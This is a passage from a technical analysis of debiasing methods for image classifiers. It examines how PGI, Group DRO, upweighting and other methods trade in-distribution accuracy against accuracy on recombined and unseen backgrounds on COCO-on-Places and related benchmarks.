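The same reasoning raises a doubt about the experiment. As the penalty weakens, training should become indistinguishable from ERM, and the search included a penalty of 0.0001, ten times weaker than the one selected for Biased MNIST. Either that penalty also reduced accuracy by several points, or selection on the validation images missed a better setting, or the code for spectral decoupling on OccamResNet-18 differed from the baseline in some other way. Running the same code with the penalty set to zero would help separate these possibilities. If accuracy returned to about 65%, that would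 mean the penalty caused the loss, whereas if it stayed near 55%, the cause would be something else in the code or settings.

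## Where in-distribution accuracy is lost

PGI was the only method that clearly improved ResNet-18's accuracy on recombined backgrounds, by 7.1 points, but it also lost the most accuracy on in-distribution images. That loss was 7.4 points, or about 67 of the 900 in-distribution test images (computed). Some loss makes sense because the background does predict the label in those images, but a method can also lose in-distribution accuracy without gaining any on recombined backgrounds.

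### What the background is worth

The value of the background depends on how well the network recognises objects. ERM with ResNet-18 scored 53.2% on unseen backgrounds, where the scene gives little help. Suppose this means that the network recognises the object in 47.4% of images and guesses among the nine classes in the rest. It could handle the unrecognised objects in two ways (all values computed):

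| If the object is unrecognisable | In-distribution | Unseen | Recombined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go by the scene | 90.6% | 53.2% | 47.4% |
| Guess | 53.2% | 53.2% | 53.2% |

A network that ignores backgrounds completely has to guess when it doesn't recognise the object. Ignoring them lowers in-distribution accuracy by 37 points and raises accuracy on recombined backgrounds by about 6. If the network recognised 99% of the objects, as it might with handwritten digits, guessing on the rest would lower in-distribution accuracy by less than one point.

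A network that relied on the background only when it couldn't recognise the object would beat the ERM network on both kinds of image (84.9% and 35.6%). So part of the improvement on recombined backgrounds should be possible without losing in-distribution accuracy. In the earlier example of the mixed rule, if the canyon had less influence than the hull, the network would recognise a boat in a canyon. It would still recognise an airplane there, because both clues favour "airplane". The trade-off between the two kinds of accuracy starts with objects that the network can't recognise.

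In practice, a network can partly recognize an object, so this calculation is optimistic. A network that often mistakes blurry zebras for horses would do better in-distribution by using the desert background, even when it has some evidence from the object. *Adaptive Contextual Perception* (2023) uses COCO objects on Places scenes to test two settings, one where the network has to ignore the background and one where the background helps it identify an ambiguous object.

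### Losses that gain nothing

Ahmed and colleagues had another reason to expect lower in-distribution accuracy. Robust features may be harder to learn than the dominant correlation, and a network that learns objects less well will lose accuracy on every background.

Penalties can also suppress useful features. *DivIL* (2025) calls this over-invariance and demonstrates it on synthetic data with eight stable and eight misleading dimensions. IRM and risk extrapolation learned some stable features there less well than others. *GRIT* (2025) describes a similar risk for methods that train on pairs of inputs that should receive the same prediction. If some pairs are wrong, the network may discard information that is useful everywhere. PGI has a comparable problem if its inferred groups separate easy boats from difficult ones.

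Lower confidence is a less convincing explanation, since it affects accuracy only if the correct class no longer has the highest score. Spectral decoupling limits confidence by design, yet it did not reduce ResNet-18's in-distribution accuracy.

Accuracy on unseen backgrounds is a rough guide to why in-distribution accuracy has fallen. If accuracy on unseen backgrounds holds steady, the network has probably stopped using some of the background. If both fall, it has probably become worse at recognising objects.

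### The losses on COCO-on-Places

The table shows how much each method changes in-distribution accuracy, in percentage points, relative to ERM on the same network. All of these differences are computed. The Wide ResNet results use inferred groups.

| Method | ResNet-18 | OccamResNet-18 | Wide ResNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spectral decoupling | +0.4 | +0.8 | not tested |
| Group upweighting | 0.0 | −1.1 | +0.1 |
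| Group DRO | −3.3 | −5.4 | −5.0 |
| PGI | −7.4 | −1.2 | −6.1 |

Spectral decoupling and upweighting did not reduce in-distribution accuracy on ResNet-18, but they did not improve accuracy on recombined backgrounds either, most likely because they barely changed how the network used the scene. Upweighting lowered in-distribution accuracy on OccamResNet-18, but the drop is within the run-to-run interval of about ±1.2 points (computed).

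Group DRO's loss of in-distribution accuracy looks avoidable. On ResNet-18 it lost 3.3 points in-distribution and 3.9 on unseen backgrounds (computed), and it gained nothing on recombined ones. On OccamResNet-18 it lowered all three scores. The network seems to have learned the objects less well. On the Wide ResNet, however, it gained 2.7 points on recombined backgrounds, so some of its in-distribution loss there may come from using the scene less.

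PGI's loss of in-distribution accuracy on ResNet-18 has a different pattern. Accuracy on unseen backgrounds barely changed, from 53.2% to 52.8%, so the network probably recognised objects about as well as before and relied less on the background. If accuracy on minority images also stayed the same, accuracy on majority images fell by about 9 percentage points (computed).

The penalty explains why PGI loses so much in-distribution accuracy. For example, a network that uses the scene only when it can't recognise the object classifies every boat on a beach correctly, but only about half of the boats at lighthouses. The average predictions for the two groups are far apart, so PGI penalises this network heavily even though it handles both kinds of image well. The network can reduce the penalty by ignoring the beach when it can't recognise a boat, which is when the beach is most useful as a clue.

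Other methods reached similar accuracy on recombined backgrounds while losing less accuracy in-distribution. With inferred groups on the Wide ResNet, cMMD, the feature-matching alternative to PGI, lost 1.4 points in-distribution and gained 6.7 on recombined backgrounds, while PGI lost 6.1 and gained 7.1 (all computed). So most of PGI's loss in that experiment was avoidable. One possible reason is that cMMD's penalty has an upper limit, because a Gaussian kernel never exceeds one, whereas PGI's KL divergence has no limit. Using the background could then reduce the classification loss by more than cMMD's penalty adds, while PGI's penalty could always grow enough to outweigh that benefit. Ahmed and colleagues did not test this explanation.

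OccamResNet-18 did even better without any debiasing method. Compared with ERM on ResNet-18, it scored 0.9 points lower in-distribution and 7.8 higher on recombined backgrounds. The small loss may come partly from predicting at an earlier exit. In a single run reported by Shrestha and colleagues, always using the last exit would have raised in-distribution accuracy by 0.8 points and lowered accuracy on recombined backgrounds by 2.1 (computed). They also trained both networks on 100 classes of ordinary ImageNet photographs. Top-five accuracy was 92.1% with OccamResNet-18 and 92.6% with ResNet-18, so the design lowered accuracy only slightly there too.

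### Why PGI lost less on OccamResNet-18

PGI lowered in-distribution accuracy on OccamResNet-18 by only 1.2 points, just inside its run-to-run interval of about ±1.2 (computed). The selected PGI penalty was 50 times weaker than on ResNet-18, and all three COCO-on-Places scores stayed close to those without PGI. The weak penalty could therefore explain the small loss, although Shrestha and colleagues present the small losses on this network as a sign of its robustness.

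The architecture may still be indirectly responsible. If OccamResNet-18 already avoids many of the mistakes that PGI would correct, a strong penalty helps less, and the search will choose a weak one. This would explain the choice of penalty, but not how much accuracy this network would lose with a strong one. We could find out by training OccamResNet-18 with a penalty of 50 and ResNet-18 with a penalty of 1, and reporting accuracy on all three test sets.

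On Biased MNIST, PGI, with a selected penalty of 50, raised OccamResNet-18's accuracy on digits with the usual value of each misleading factor. Accuracy rose from 94.6% to 95.4% for digits of the usual size and from 81.6% to 88.6% for those with the usual background texture. This suggests that a strong penalty does not always reduce accuracy on images that follow the familiar pattern. However, the other five factors are random in these test images, so these figures do not measure in-distribution accuracy.

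### The collapse on COCO-on-Colours

On the Wide ResNet, upweighting did not lower in-distribution accuracy on COCO-on-Places, but lowered it from 90.6% to 42.4% on COCO-on-Colours, which has the same objects on plain coloured backgrounds. Accuracy on recombined colours rose from 1.1% to 49.1%, and accuracy on unseen colours was 47.6%. The three scores with upweighting are fairly close, as one would expect from a network that ignores colour and guesses when it can't recognise the object.

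Ahmed and colleagues don't report the weight they selected. Accuracy most likely collapsed because the majority images had almost no weight, so the network learned mainly from the 160 minority images in each class. Group DRO's accuracy also collapsed, to 43.1% in-distribution and 43.2% on recombined colours.

Very little of this loss was necessary. PGI scored 78.2% in-distribution and 51.6% on recombined colours, so it beat upweighting on both. The outcome also depended heavily on which validation images Ahmed and colleagues used to choose the settings:

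| Validation images | Upweighting, in-distribution | Upweighting, recombined | PGI, in-distribution | PGI, recombined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unseen and recombined | 42.4% | 49.1% | 78.2% | 51.6% |
| Unseen only | 73.2% | 39.8% | 85.8% | 38.9% |
| Unseen and in-distribution | 90.3% | 10.6% | 85.8% | 38.9% |
| In-distribution only | 91.1% | 4.4% | 91.9% | 2.8% |

With unseen and in-distribution validation images, upweighting gained 9.5 points on recombined colours and lost 0.3 in-distribution (computed), which is well within the noise. The simple calculation predicts this kind of gain without a loss. The last few points on recombined colours came with a much larger loss. Choosing settings on recombined as well as unseen colours, rather than on unseen colours alone, gained 9.3 points on recombined colours but lost 30.8 in-distribution (computed).

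cMMD even improved on both. When Ahmed and colleagues tuned it on in-distribution images alone, it scored 92.5% in-distribution and 10.5% on recombined colours. The in-distribution gain over ERM is 1.9 points, with an interval of about ±1.4 (computed). But cMMD had 51 combinations of settings to choose from, while ERM had no comparable search.

### How validation images set the trade-off

On COCO-on-Places, the same experiment shows a more gradual trade-off for PGI. The table gives the Wide ResNet's scores with oracle groups. Within each column, the training algorithm and group labels stay the same, and only the validation images used to choose the settings change.

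| Validation images | PGI, in-distribution | PGI, recombined | cMMD, in-distribution | cMMD, recombined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unseen and recombined | 70.6% | 42.7% | 75.1% | 37.4% |
| Unseen only | 76.0% | 37.3% | 80.0% | 35.6% |
| Unseen and in-distribution | 78.7% | 32.8% | 79.6% | 34.8% |
| In-distribution only | 81.2% | 29.2% | 81.6% | 29.2% |

PGI tuned only on in-distribution images was no different from ERM, which scored 81.1% in-distribution and 29.2% on recombined backgrounds. In the other three rows, PGI gained between 1.3 and 1.6 points on recombined backgrounds for each point it lost in-distribution (computed). cMMD tuned on unseen backgrounds gained 6.4 points and lost 1.0 in-distribution, which is within the noise (computed).

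A single published score for PGI therefore depends on which errors researchers chose to prioritize through the validation set. Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022) found in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets* that in-distribution and shifted accuracy can move in opposite directions on real-world datasets as well as artificial benchmarks. They point out that when this happens, selecting models by in-distribution accuracy necessarily misses the ones that do best under the shift.

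Ahmed and colleagues suggest that practitioners who know how often unusual images will occur should weight the validation data to match. They did not train on the validation images, although practitioners normally would. Training on recombined images would have made the test much easier, as it did in their digit experiment.

### When PGI overtakes ERM

Suppose a share $s$ of the images in use have recombined backgrounds and the rest are in-distribution. If a method loses $L$ points in-distribution and gains $G$ points on recombined backgrounds, its overall accuracy equals that of ERM when

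$$(1-s)L = sG \quad\Rightarrow\quad s = \frac{L}{L+G}$$

For PGI on ResNet-18, this gives $7.4/(7.4+7.1) = 0.51$. More than half of the images would need recombined backgrounds before PGI had the higher overall accuracy. Here are the same figures for the other comparisons on COCO-on-Places (all values computed):

| Method and network | Lost in-distribution | Gained on recombined | Break-even share |
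|---|---|---|---|
| PGI, ResNet-18, oracle groups | 7.4 | 7.1 | 51% |
| PGI, Wide ResNet, inferred groups | 6.1 | 7.1 | 46% |
| PGI, Wide ResNet, oracle groups | 10.4 | 13.5 | 44% |
| cMMD, Wide ResNet, inferred groups | 1.4 | 6.7 | 18% |
| OccamResNet-18 in place of ResNet-18 | 0.9 | 7.8 | 10% |

Variation between runs makes the figure for ResNet-18 uncertain by about 5 percentage points either way, if the errors in $L$ and $G$ are independent (computed). The shares for cMMD and OccamResNet-18 could be close to zero, because their in-distribution losses are no larger than the variation between runs.

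The best settings also depend on $s$. On the Wide ResNet with oracle groups, the milder PGI settings chosen on unseen backgrounds overtake ERM at $s$ = 39%, and the stronger settings overtake the milder ones at about 50%. But cMMD with oracle groups, also tuned on unseen backgrounds, beats ERM from 14% and stays ahead of both versions of PGI up to 57% (all computed), so PGI is the best of these options only if most images have recombined backgrounds.

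This calculation weights all mistakes equally. If a mistake on a recombined image counts $k$ times as much as one on an in-distribution image, the break-even share becomes $L/(L+kG)$. With $k = 10$, it falls from 51% to about 9% for PGI on ResNet-18 (computed). Ahmed and colleagues mention self-driving cars as a case where it can be worth giving up some accuracy in familiar conditions to cope better with unexpected ones.

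### Recent evidence on avoiding the loss

Grunenwald, Crabbé and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Spurious Correlations*, compared IRM with ERM on three text-classification datasets, each with three kinds of misleading feature. In all nine experiments, IRM had lower in-distribution accuracy, by 2.2 to 11.7 points, but it gained 6.9 to 58.1 points when the misleading feature pointed to the wrong label. Both methods trained a single linear layer on the same frozen language model, so a difference in capacity can't explain the loss. Grunenwald and colleagues attribute it to discarding features that are predictive in-distribution. Because the language model was frozen, though, training could not produce better features to replace them, which may have made the loss harder to avoid.

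*Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025), which fine-tuned two models that answer questions about images, reports a similar pattern. As the share of training examples with misleading cues increased, accuracy rose on such examples and fell on ordinary ones. The paper suggests that the models may need shortcuts to do well on ordinary examples. But each added example with a misleading cue replaced an ordinary one, so the loss may also come from training on fewer ordinary examples.

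Some of the loss comes from correcting too strongly. *Project-Probe-Aggregate* (2025) varied a setting that gives minority groups a larger margin, using a pretrained network on Waterbirds, CelebA and MetaShift. As the setting increased from 0 to 2, average accuracy fell steadily, while worst-group accuracy generally peaked at around 1 and then fell too.

*Re-evaluating Group Robustness via Adaptive Class-Specific Scaling* (2024) reports that all the methods it compared traded average accuracy against robust accuracy. Rescaling an ordinary ERM network's class scores after training reproduced much of this trade-off. Rescaling can help on CelebA, where the rarest group is in the smaller class. It would do little on COCO-on-Places, where every class has the same mix of majority and minority images, because raising the boat score would help boats on beaches as well as boats at lighthouses.

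Methods that explicitly separate objects from backgrounds give more encouraging results. *Discovering Fine-Grained Visual-Concept Relations by Disentangled Optimal Transport Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) links parts of an image to concepts, such as the colour of a bird's wing, and classifies the image from those concepts. It was tested on photographs of birds and dogs, with a background colour tied to the class in 80% of training images. In-distribution accuracy was comparable to that of the baselines, and accuracy was much higher than theirs when only 30% of test images had the colour tied to their class. This is a milder shift than recombined backgrounds, since those 30% still had the familiar colour.

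In *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds*, Roder and Schweighofer (2026) cut out objects and paste them onto other training backgrounds, which supplies the counterexamples that COCO-on-Places lacks. On Waterbirds, their method had the highest worst-group accuracy, and several older methods also improved on ERM without losing overall accuracy. Group DRO, for example, raised worst-group accuracy from 74.9% to 82.2% and overall accuracy from 93.6% to 94.8%.

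However, overall accuracy here differs from in-distribution accuracy, because about 95% of the Waterbirds training images have the usual background (computed), compared with only half of the test images. Suppose a method lowers accuracy on usual backgrounds from 99% to 97% and raises it on unusual ones from 75% to 90%. Test accuracy would rise from 87.0% to 93.5%, but accuracy weighted by the training set's proportions would fall from 97.8% to 96.7% (all computed). Roder and Schweighofer chose the unweighted measure because some of their experiments have different groups in training and testing. It suits those experiments, but it can hide a loss like the one PGI had on COCO-on-Places.

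## When gains carry over to unseen backgrounds

On ResNet-18, PGI raised accuracy by 7.1 points on recombined backgrounds but did not raise it on unseen ones. Recognising a boat on a recombined background, such as a canyon, requires the network to ignore a familiar scene that suggests the wrong class, whereas an unseen background, such as a waterfall, requires it to handle a kind of scene that was not in its training data.

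*OoD-Bench* (2021) calls these two problems correlation shift and diversity shift. In a correlation shift, the training and test sets contain the same features but pair them with different labels. In a diversity shift, some features occur in only one of the two sets. *OoD-Bench* measures diversity shift as half the total probability of such features in the two sets. Computed with the type of scene as the feature, diversity shift is 1, the maximum, for unseen backgrounds and only 0.1 for recombined backgrounds, where the test set merely lacks the four minority scenes. According to *DecAug* (2020), many methods designed for shifted data can handle only one of the two shifts.

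### Why one ability need not bring the other

In the earlier example of the mixed rule, suppose PGI reduces the canyon's contribution to the airplane logit from 5 to 2, below the 3 that a hull adds to the boat logit. The network now recognises the boat in the canyon. But it already recognised the boat at the waterfall, so its accuracy on unseen backgrounds stays the same. Its remaining mistakes at waterfalls mostly involve boats it barely detects, and a weaker response to canyons doesn't help with those.

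Some of the gain can carry over when a new scene resembles an old one. A zen garden contains sand, so it might add 2 to the zebra logit. If a blurry hull adds only 1 to the boat logit, the network predicts "zebra". A penalty that reduces the effect of sand to 0.5 corrects this mistake too.

A penalty can't correct a response to something that is missing from the training images. PGI compares predictions on majority and minority training images, so if none of them shows falling water, a feature that responds only to falling water doesn't affect the penalty. Group weights and the logit penalty of spectral decoupling also act only on training images.

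Xu and Jaakkola (2021), in *Learning Representations that Support Robust Transfer of Predictors*, found that misleading cues and novelty can interact. They placed COCO objects on Places scenes and varied the objects' colours independently of the label. When only the distribution of colours changed at test time, every method did about as well as a network trained on data from the test distribution. When the pairing of objects and scenes also changed, the change in colours lowered accuracy further. An unfamiliar colour was therefore mainly a problem for networks that had also learned a misleading cue. This suggests that relying less on scenes could help with novelty too, although a new object colour is a much smaller change than a new scene.

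### The scores on unseen scenes

The table gives accuracy on the unseen backgrounds of COCO-on-Places, with the computed change from ERM on the same network in brackets. Upweighting and Group DRO used oracle groups on the two versions of ResNet-18 and inferred groups on the Wide ResNet.

| Method | ResNet-18 | OccamResNet-18 | Wide ResNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 53.2% | 55.8% | 45.3% |
| Spectral decoupling | 52.8% (−0.4) | 55.3% (−0.5) | not tested |
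| Group upweighting | 52.3% (−0.9) | 56.6% (+0.8) | 45.8% (+0.6) |
| Group DRO | 49.3% (−3.9) | 50.7% (−5.1) | 43.7% (−1.5) |
| PGI, oracle groups | 52.8% (−0.4) | 55.3% (−0.5) | 48.1% (+2.9) |
| PGI, inferred groups | not tested | not tested | 46.1% (+0.9) |
| cMMD, inferred groups | not tested | not tested | 49.4% (+4.2) |

On ResNet-18, the changes for spectral decoupling, upweighting and PGI are all within their run-to-run intervals of ±1.0 to ±1.2 points (computed). Group DRO did worse than ERM on all three networks, by more than the noise.

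With no debiasing method on either model, OccamResNet-18 scored 2.6 points above ResNet-18. Variation between runs gives an interval of ±1.4 points, which widens to about ±3.0 if the choice of test images adds a standard error of 1.4 points, as in the earlier example (both intervals computed). Upweighting raised OccamResNet-18's score by 0.8 points to 56.6%, the highest in the table, but a gain that small could easily be due to chance.

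In a single run, exit 1 of OccamResNet-18 stopped 54.6% of the in-distribution images and 39.4% of the recombined ones, but only 13.1% of those with unseen backgrounds. Shrestha and colleagues suspect that the gates never learned to stop an image with an unfamiliar background. This wasted computation but did little harm to accuracy. On the unseen images, accuracy was 54.7% with the exits the gates chose (computed) and would have been 55.4% with the last exit every time.

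The results on unseen backgrounds also help explain why spectral decoupling hurt OccamResNet-18. The method lowered accuracy by 4.0 points on recombined backgrounds but by only 0.5 on unseen ones, and it raised in-distribution accuracy by 0.8. A network that recognises objects as well as before but relies more on familiar scenes would produce this pattern, which fits the conjecture that the penalty made the network use misleading features it would otherwise have neglected.

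### Why the two studies disagree about PGI

PGI gained 2.9 points on the Wide ResNet and lost 0.4 on ResNet-18. The 3.3-point difference has an interval of about ±1.5 from variation between runs (computed), so randomness in training is unlikely to explain it. Group labels can't explain it either, because both experiments used oracle groups.

Tuning is a more plausible explanation. When Ahmed and colleagues chose the settings on different validation images, the Wide ResNet trained with ERM reached 45.3% accuracy on unseen backgrounds.

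| Validation images | PGI, inferred | PGI, oracle | cMMD, inferred | cMMD, oracle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unseen and recombined | 46.1% | 48.1% | 49.4% | 47.9% |
| Unseen only | 47.6% | 47.5% | 49.4% | 49.0% |
| Unseen and in-distribution | 47.6% | 47.3% | 49.4% | 46.7% |
| In-distribution only | 47.6% | 45.2% | 46.6% | 45.5% |

PGI with oracle groups gained at least 2.0 points whenever the validation set included unseen backgrounds (computed). The only setting with no gain was tuning on in-distribution images alone, which Shrestha and colleagues did not do. Penalty strength probably doesn't explain the difference either, because the weight they selected for ResNet-18 matches the one in Ahmed and colleagues' example command.

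The remaining possible explanations are the architecture and the training procedure. The procedures differed in batch size, number of epochs and probably how the penalty grew during training. The Wide ResNet also had more room to improve, since even with PGI it scored 5.1 points below ResNet-18 with ERM (computed). Perhaps it had learned the objects less well and PGI made up for part of that. But each study used a different network and a different procedure, so the results can't separate the effect of architecture from that of procedure. Training both networks with both procedures would separate them.

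In the same table, gains on recombined backgrounds did not always carry over to unseen ones, even within one network. With inferred groups, adding recombined images to the unseen validation images raised PGI's accuracy on recombined backgrounds by 4.3 points but lowered it on unseen ones by 1.5 (both computed). Better group labels did not reliably help on unseen backgrounds either, raising PGI's score by 2.0 points in the first row but lowering cMMD's by 1.6 (computed).

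### Better data or a better method

ERM did well on both kinds of shift on the altered version of Coloured MNIST, where the minority digits have the colours of other digits. The table compares that result with the scores Ahmed and colleagues report for the regular version.

| Minority colours in training | Method | Recombined colours | Unseen colours | Anomaly detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten other colours | ERM | 38.7% | 53.3% | 7.7% |
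| Colours of other digits | ERM | 97.6% | 85.1% | 46.6% |
| Ten other colours | Group upweighting | 84.9% | 75.0% | 28.6% |
| Ten other colours | cMMD | 97.9% | 97.2% | 78.3% |
| Ten other colours | PGI | 98.5% | 98.6% | 89.4% |

Recombining the minority colours gained 58.8 points on recombined colours and 31.8 on unseen ones (computed). A greater variety of colours can't explain the gain on unseen colours, because the altered version has nine colours and the regular one has 19 (computed).

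PGI did even better on unseen colours without these direct counterexamples, but only when tuned on shifted validation images. When Ahmed and colleagues tuned it on in-distribution images alone, it reached 63.6% on unseen colours and 58.2% on recombined ones, far below ERM on the altered dataset. Without shifted images for tuning, recolouring the minority digits would therefore help more on this dataset than adding PGI. The researchers did not report results for PGI on the altered dataset, so it is unclear whether the two gains add up.

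Counterexamples in the training data seem to help less with photographs of scenes. *Adaptive Contextual Perception* used the SceneObject dataset, which pairs ten kinds of COCO object with ten Places scenes. Between 15% and 20% of its training images show the object on a random scene from the same ten, such as a boat in a canyon (the range is computed from two slightly different descriptions in the paper). ERM still scored only 35.4% when no object was on its usual scene, compared with 72.3% in-distribution. On digits, a similar share of counterexamples almost closed this gap.

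One likely reason is that objects in small photographs are harder to recognise than digits, so the scene remains a useful cue even though it is sometimes misleading.

### Why colours are easier than scenes

PGI reached 98.6% accuracy on unseen colours in Coloured MNIST but only 46.1% on unseen scenes in COCO-on-Places, or 48.1% with oracle groups. These two datasets differ in both objects and backgrounds, but COCO-on-Colours has the same objects as COCO-on-Places. On unseen colours in COCO-on-Colours, PGI raised accuracy from 26.8% to 55.6%, and cMMD reached 55.0%.

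Difficult objects therefore limit the maximum score, but they don't prevent a large gain. If this network can achieve at most roughly 55.6% on these objects, ERM's 45.3% on unseen scenes leaves only about ten points to gain, of which cMMD gained 4.2. This estimate is rough because a plain colour also makes an object's outline easier to see, and no penalty can remove the clutter of a real scene.

The range of possible backgrounds also matters. Three numbers describe a colour, and the 19 training colours cover much of the possible range, so a network can learn to ignore colour altogether. COCO-on-Places has 13 scene types in training (computed). A waterfall is not a mixture of them, so a network that has learned to ignore those 13 may not ignore a waterfall.

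Other differences seem less important. The inferred groups were much more accurate on the colour datasets, but correct group labels raised PGI's score on unseen scenes by only two points. PGI also used group weights on the colour datasets, which could explain part of its success there, since upweighting alone reached 47.6% on unseen colours in COCO-on-Colours, 20.8 points above ERM (computed).

The COCO-on-Places test set has only three unseen scene types. If a method's gain varied between scene types with a standard deviation of 3 points, the average over three types would have a standard error of 1.7 points. The published standard deviations don't include this variation, because every run uses the same three types. PGI's gain of 2.9 points on the Wide ResNet might not hold for three other scene types.

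Later datasets cover more kinds of background. *Concept Regions Matter* (2025) places each object on 20 types of background. *Robust Novelty Detection through Style-Conscious Feature Ranking* (2023) groups Places scenes into nine environments, such as forest and seaside. The second dataset keeps a composite image only if CLIP, a network that matches images with text, can identify the object both in the scene and on plain white. A similar filter on COCO-on-Places would leave fewer unrecognisable objects, so the unseen score would better reflect the effect of the scene.

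### Anomaly detection as a further check

Ahmed and colleagues' anomaly test also checks whether a network has learned the objects, because the network has to be more confident about a boat at a waterfall than about a motorcycle on a beach. PGI raised the score from 7.7% to 89.4% on Coloured MNIST, which is strong evidence that the network based its confidence on the shape of the digit.

On COCO-on-Places, the scores stayed close to the 10% expected from a random ranking. ERM reached 9.2%, upweighting 9.8%, cMMD 9.8% and PGI 11.1%, or 12.6% with oracle groups. PGI's gains are larger than the variation between runs, but even 12.6% is too low for the network to be useful for picking out the motorcycles. PGI may also have gained partly by lowering the network's confidence on familiar scenes, which would move motorcycles up the ranking even if the network were no better at recognizing boats.

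cMMD had the best accuracy on unseen scenes and yet did no better than chance here. On COCO-on-Colours, cMMD and PGI were almost equal on unseen colours, but cMMD scored 8.8% on anomaly detection and PGI 18.8%. PGI was also far ahead of cMMD on recombined colours. This makes sense, because the motorcycles appear on familiar majority backgrounds, so the test mainly penalises a network that trusts those backgrounds.

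In the easier version of the test that Shrestha and colleagues used, all scores were between 19.3% and 22.3%. OccamResNet-18, with no debiasing method, scored highest, but its 2.2-point lead over ERM on ResNet-18 is within the interval of about ±3.3 (computed).

A network may score low even if it has learned something about objects. A motorcycle has wheels, like a bus or a truck, so a network that ignored the scene might still confidently classify a motorcycle as one of these. Zeros look less like the other digits than motorcycles look like buses or trucks, which may be another reason for the high scores on Coloured MNIST.

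### What predicts success on shifted backgrounds

*Adaptive Contextual Perception* searched for internal network properties that predict how well networks handle shifted backgrounds. It trained 170 Wide ResNets on SceneObject and 170 on ColorObject, which has the same objects on coloured backgrounds. One test placed objects on the backgrounds of other classes. The other kept the usual background but blurred or otherwise corrupted the object, so the background helped identify it. Networks that did better on one test tended to do worse on the other, with correlations of −0.94 on ColorObject and −0.88 on SceneObject.

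The paper proposes that a network needs two properties to do well on both tests. It should represent objects and backgrounds separately, which the paper calls factorisation, and it should give objects more weight than backgrounds without ignoring backgrounds completely. One of its measures of factorisation is

$$1 - \frac{\mathrm{var}_{fg \mid bg}}{\mathrm{var}_{fg}}$$

where $\mathrm{var}_{fg}$ is how much the network's features vary when the object changes, and $\mathrm{var}_{fg \mid bg}$ is the part of that variation that falls along the directions the network uses for backgrounds. If changing the object produces a variance of 10, and 1 of that lies along background directions, the score is 0.9. To measure weighting, the paper replaces the object and the background in turn and subtracts the change caused by a new background from the change caused by a new object.

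These measures, taken on in-distribution images, predicted average accuracy on the two tests very well. On ColorObject, in-distribution accuracy alone explained 19% of the variation between networks. Adding the training method raised this to 51%, and adding both properties raised it to 96%. On SceneObject, the figures were 69%, 70% and 87%.

However, the sample of networks was unusual, because 110 of each set of 170 were trained with the paper's own method, which rewards recognising objects and backgrounds in varying proportions. The networks therefore differed by design in one of the properties the paper measured, which may have made prediction easier than it would be among networks trained with, say, ERM and PGI.

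The properties were also changed directly in ten ERM networks. On SceneObject, rotating the object features towards the background features lowered accuracy on recombined backgrounds by 18.2% and raised it on corrupted objects by 6.0%. Changing the weights had much smaller effects. Weakening the background features raised accuracy on recombined backgrounds by 0.35 points and lowered it on corrupted objects by 0.92. This is evidence that separate representations matter for ignoring a misleading background, and that reweighting the existing features achieves little by itself.

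Both tests reuse the ten training scenes, so none of these networks was tested on an unseen scene. Factorisation could help with a new scene, such as a waterfall, if the network represents it along the same directions as beaches and canyons, because the last layer could then ignore all scenes in the same way. If the waterfall instead activates the features for objects, a network could score highly on factorisation and still fail on waterfall images. Researchers could check this by measuring how much the object features change when a waterfall replaces a beach, and whether PGI or cMMD reduces that change.

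## Pretrained networks and later background benchmarks

On COCO-on-Places, the small networks compared so far had to learn to recognize objects such as boats and zebras from 7,200 small composite images. Most researchers now take a network already trained to classify a large image collection such as ImageNet and fine-tune it on their own task. Such a pretrained network can detect many objects before it is fine-tuned on images with misleading backgrounds, so each method may have less to correct.

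A limited search found no later study that runs spectral decoupling, group upweighting and PGI together. *VB-Mitigator* (Sarridis, Koutlis and colleagues, 2025) provides shared code for 12 methods, including spectral decoupling and Group DRO, but not PGI or plain group upweighting. *Correct-N-Contrast* (2022) uses PGI as a baseline on Waterbirds and CelebA, but not spectral decoupling or upweighting with known groups. Ranking the three methods on pretrained networks therefore requires combining separate experiments, which rarely share settings.

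### What changes between training and test

| Benchmark | Training images | Test images | Test backgrounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 95% of birds on their usual background, land or water | Every pairing of bird and background | Familiar, in pairings that are rare in training |
| Spawrious, one-to-one | Each dog breed on its own scene (90%) or on one scene that all breeds share (10%) | Breeds on scenes they never had in training | Recombined |
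| Spawrious, many-to-many | Two breeds share one pair of scenes, and the other two share another pair | The pairs of scenes swapped | Recombined |
| UrbanCars | 95% of city and country cars on the matching background | Every pairing of car and background | Familiar, in pairings that are rare in training |
| TerraIncognita | Camera-trap photographs of animals from some locations | Photographs from other locations | New |

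Unlike COCO-on-Places, Waterbirds and UrbanCars contain direct counterexamples to the background rule. The one-to-one version of Spawrious has the same structure as COCO-on-Places but uses images from a text-to-image model instead of cut-out photographs. Of the four benchmarks other than COCO-on-Places, only TerraIncognita, from *Recognition in Terra Incognita* (Beery, Van Horn and Perona, 2018), has new backgrounds, and none of the comparisons below uses it.

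Group upweighting and PGI should both fail on the many-to-many version. Each breed appears equally often on its two scenes, so all the groups have the same size and upweighting reduces to ERM. PGI could compare a breed's average predictions on its two scenes, but the penalty would be zero for a network that uses either scene to rule out the other two breeds, because it makes the same prediction on both.

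### COCO-on-Places with a pretrained ResNet-50

Roburin, Corbière and colleagues (2022) ran the closest test of the original ranking in *Take One Gram of Neural Features, Get Enhanced Group Robustness*. They rebuilt COCO-on-Places at 224×224 pixels and fine-tuned a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet. All the baselines in this table used group labels for tuning. The bracketed changes from ERM are computed.

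| Method | Groups in training | Shifted backgrounds | In-distribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | None | 71.9% | 95.5% |
| Upweighting | Oracle | 71.7% (−0.2) | 93.7% (−1.8) |
| Group DRO | Oracle | 79.0% (+7.1) | 95.2% (−0.3) |
| Invariant risk minimisation | Oracle | 78.8% (+6.9) | 95.1% (−0.4) |
| Environment inference | Inferred | 68.5% (−3.4) | 94.8% (−0.7) |
| Just Train Twice | Inferred | 69.2% (−2.7) | 94.7% (−0.8) |

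ERM loses 23.6 points on shifted backgrounds here, compared with 49.3 for ResNet-18 on the small images (both computed). Pretraining, image size and network depth all changed at once, so the experiment can't separate their effects. The test set may also be slightly easier, because Roburin and colleagues describe its backgrounds as random. If they drew the backgrounds from all nine majority scenes, one image in nine would show the usual pairing, which would add only about three points to ERM's score (computed).

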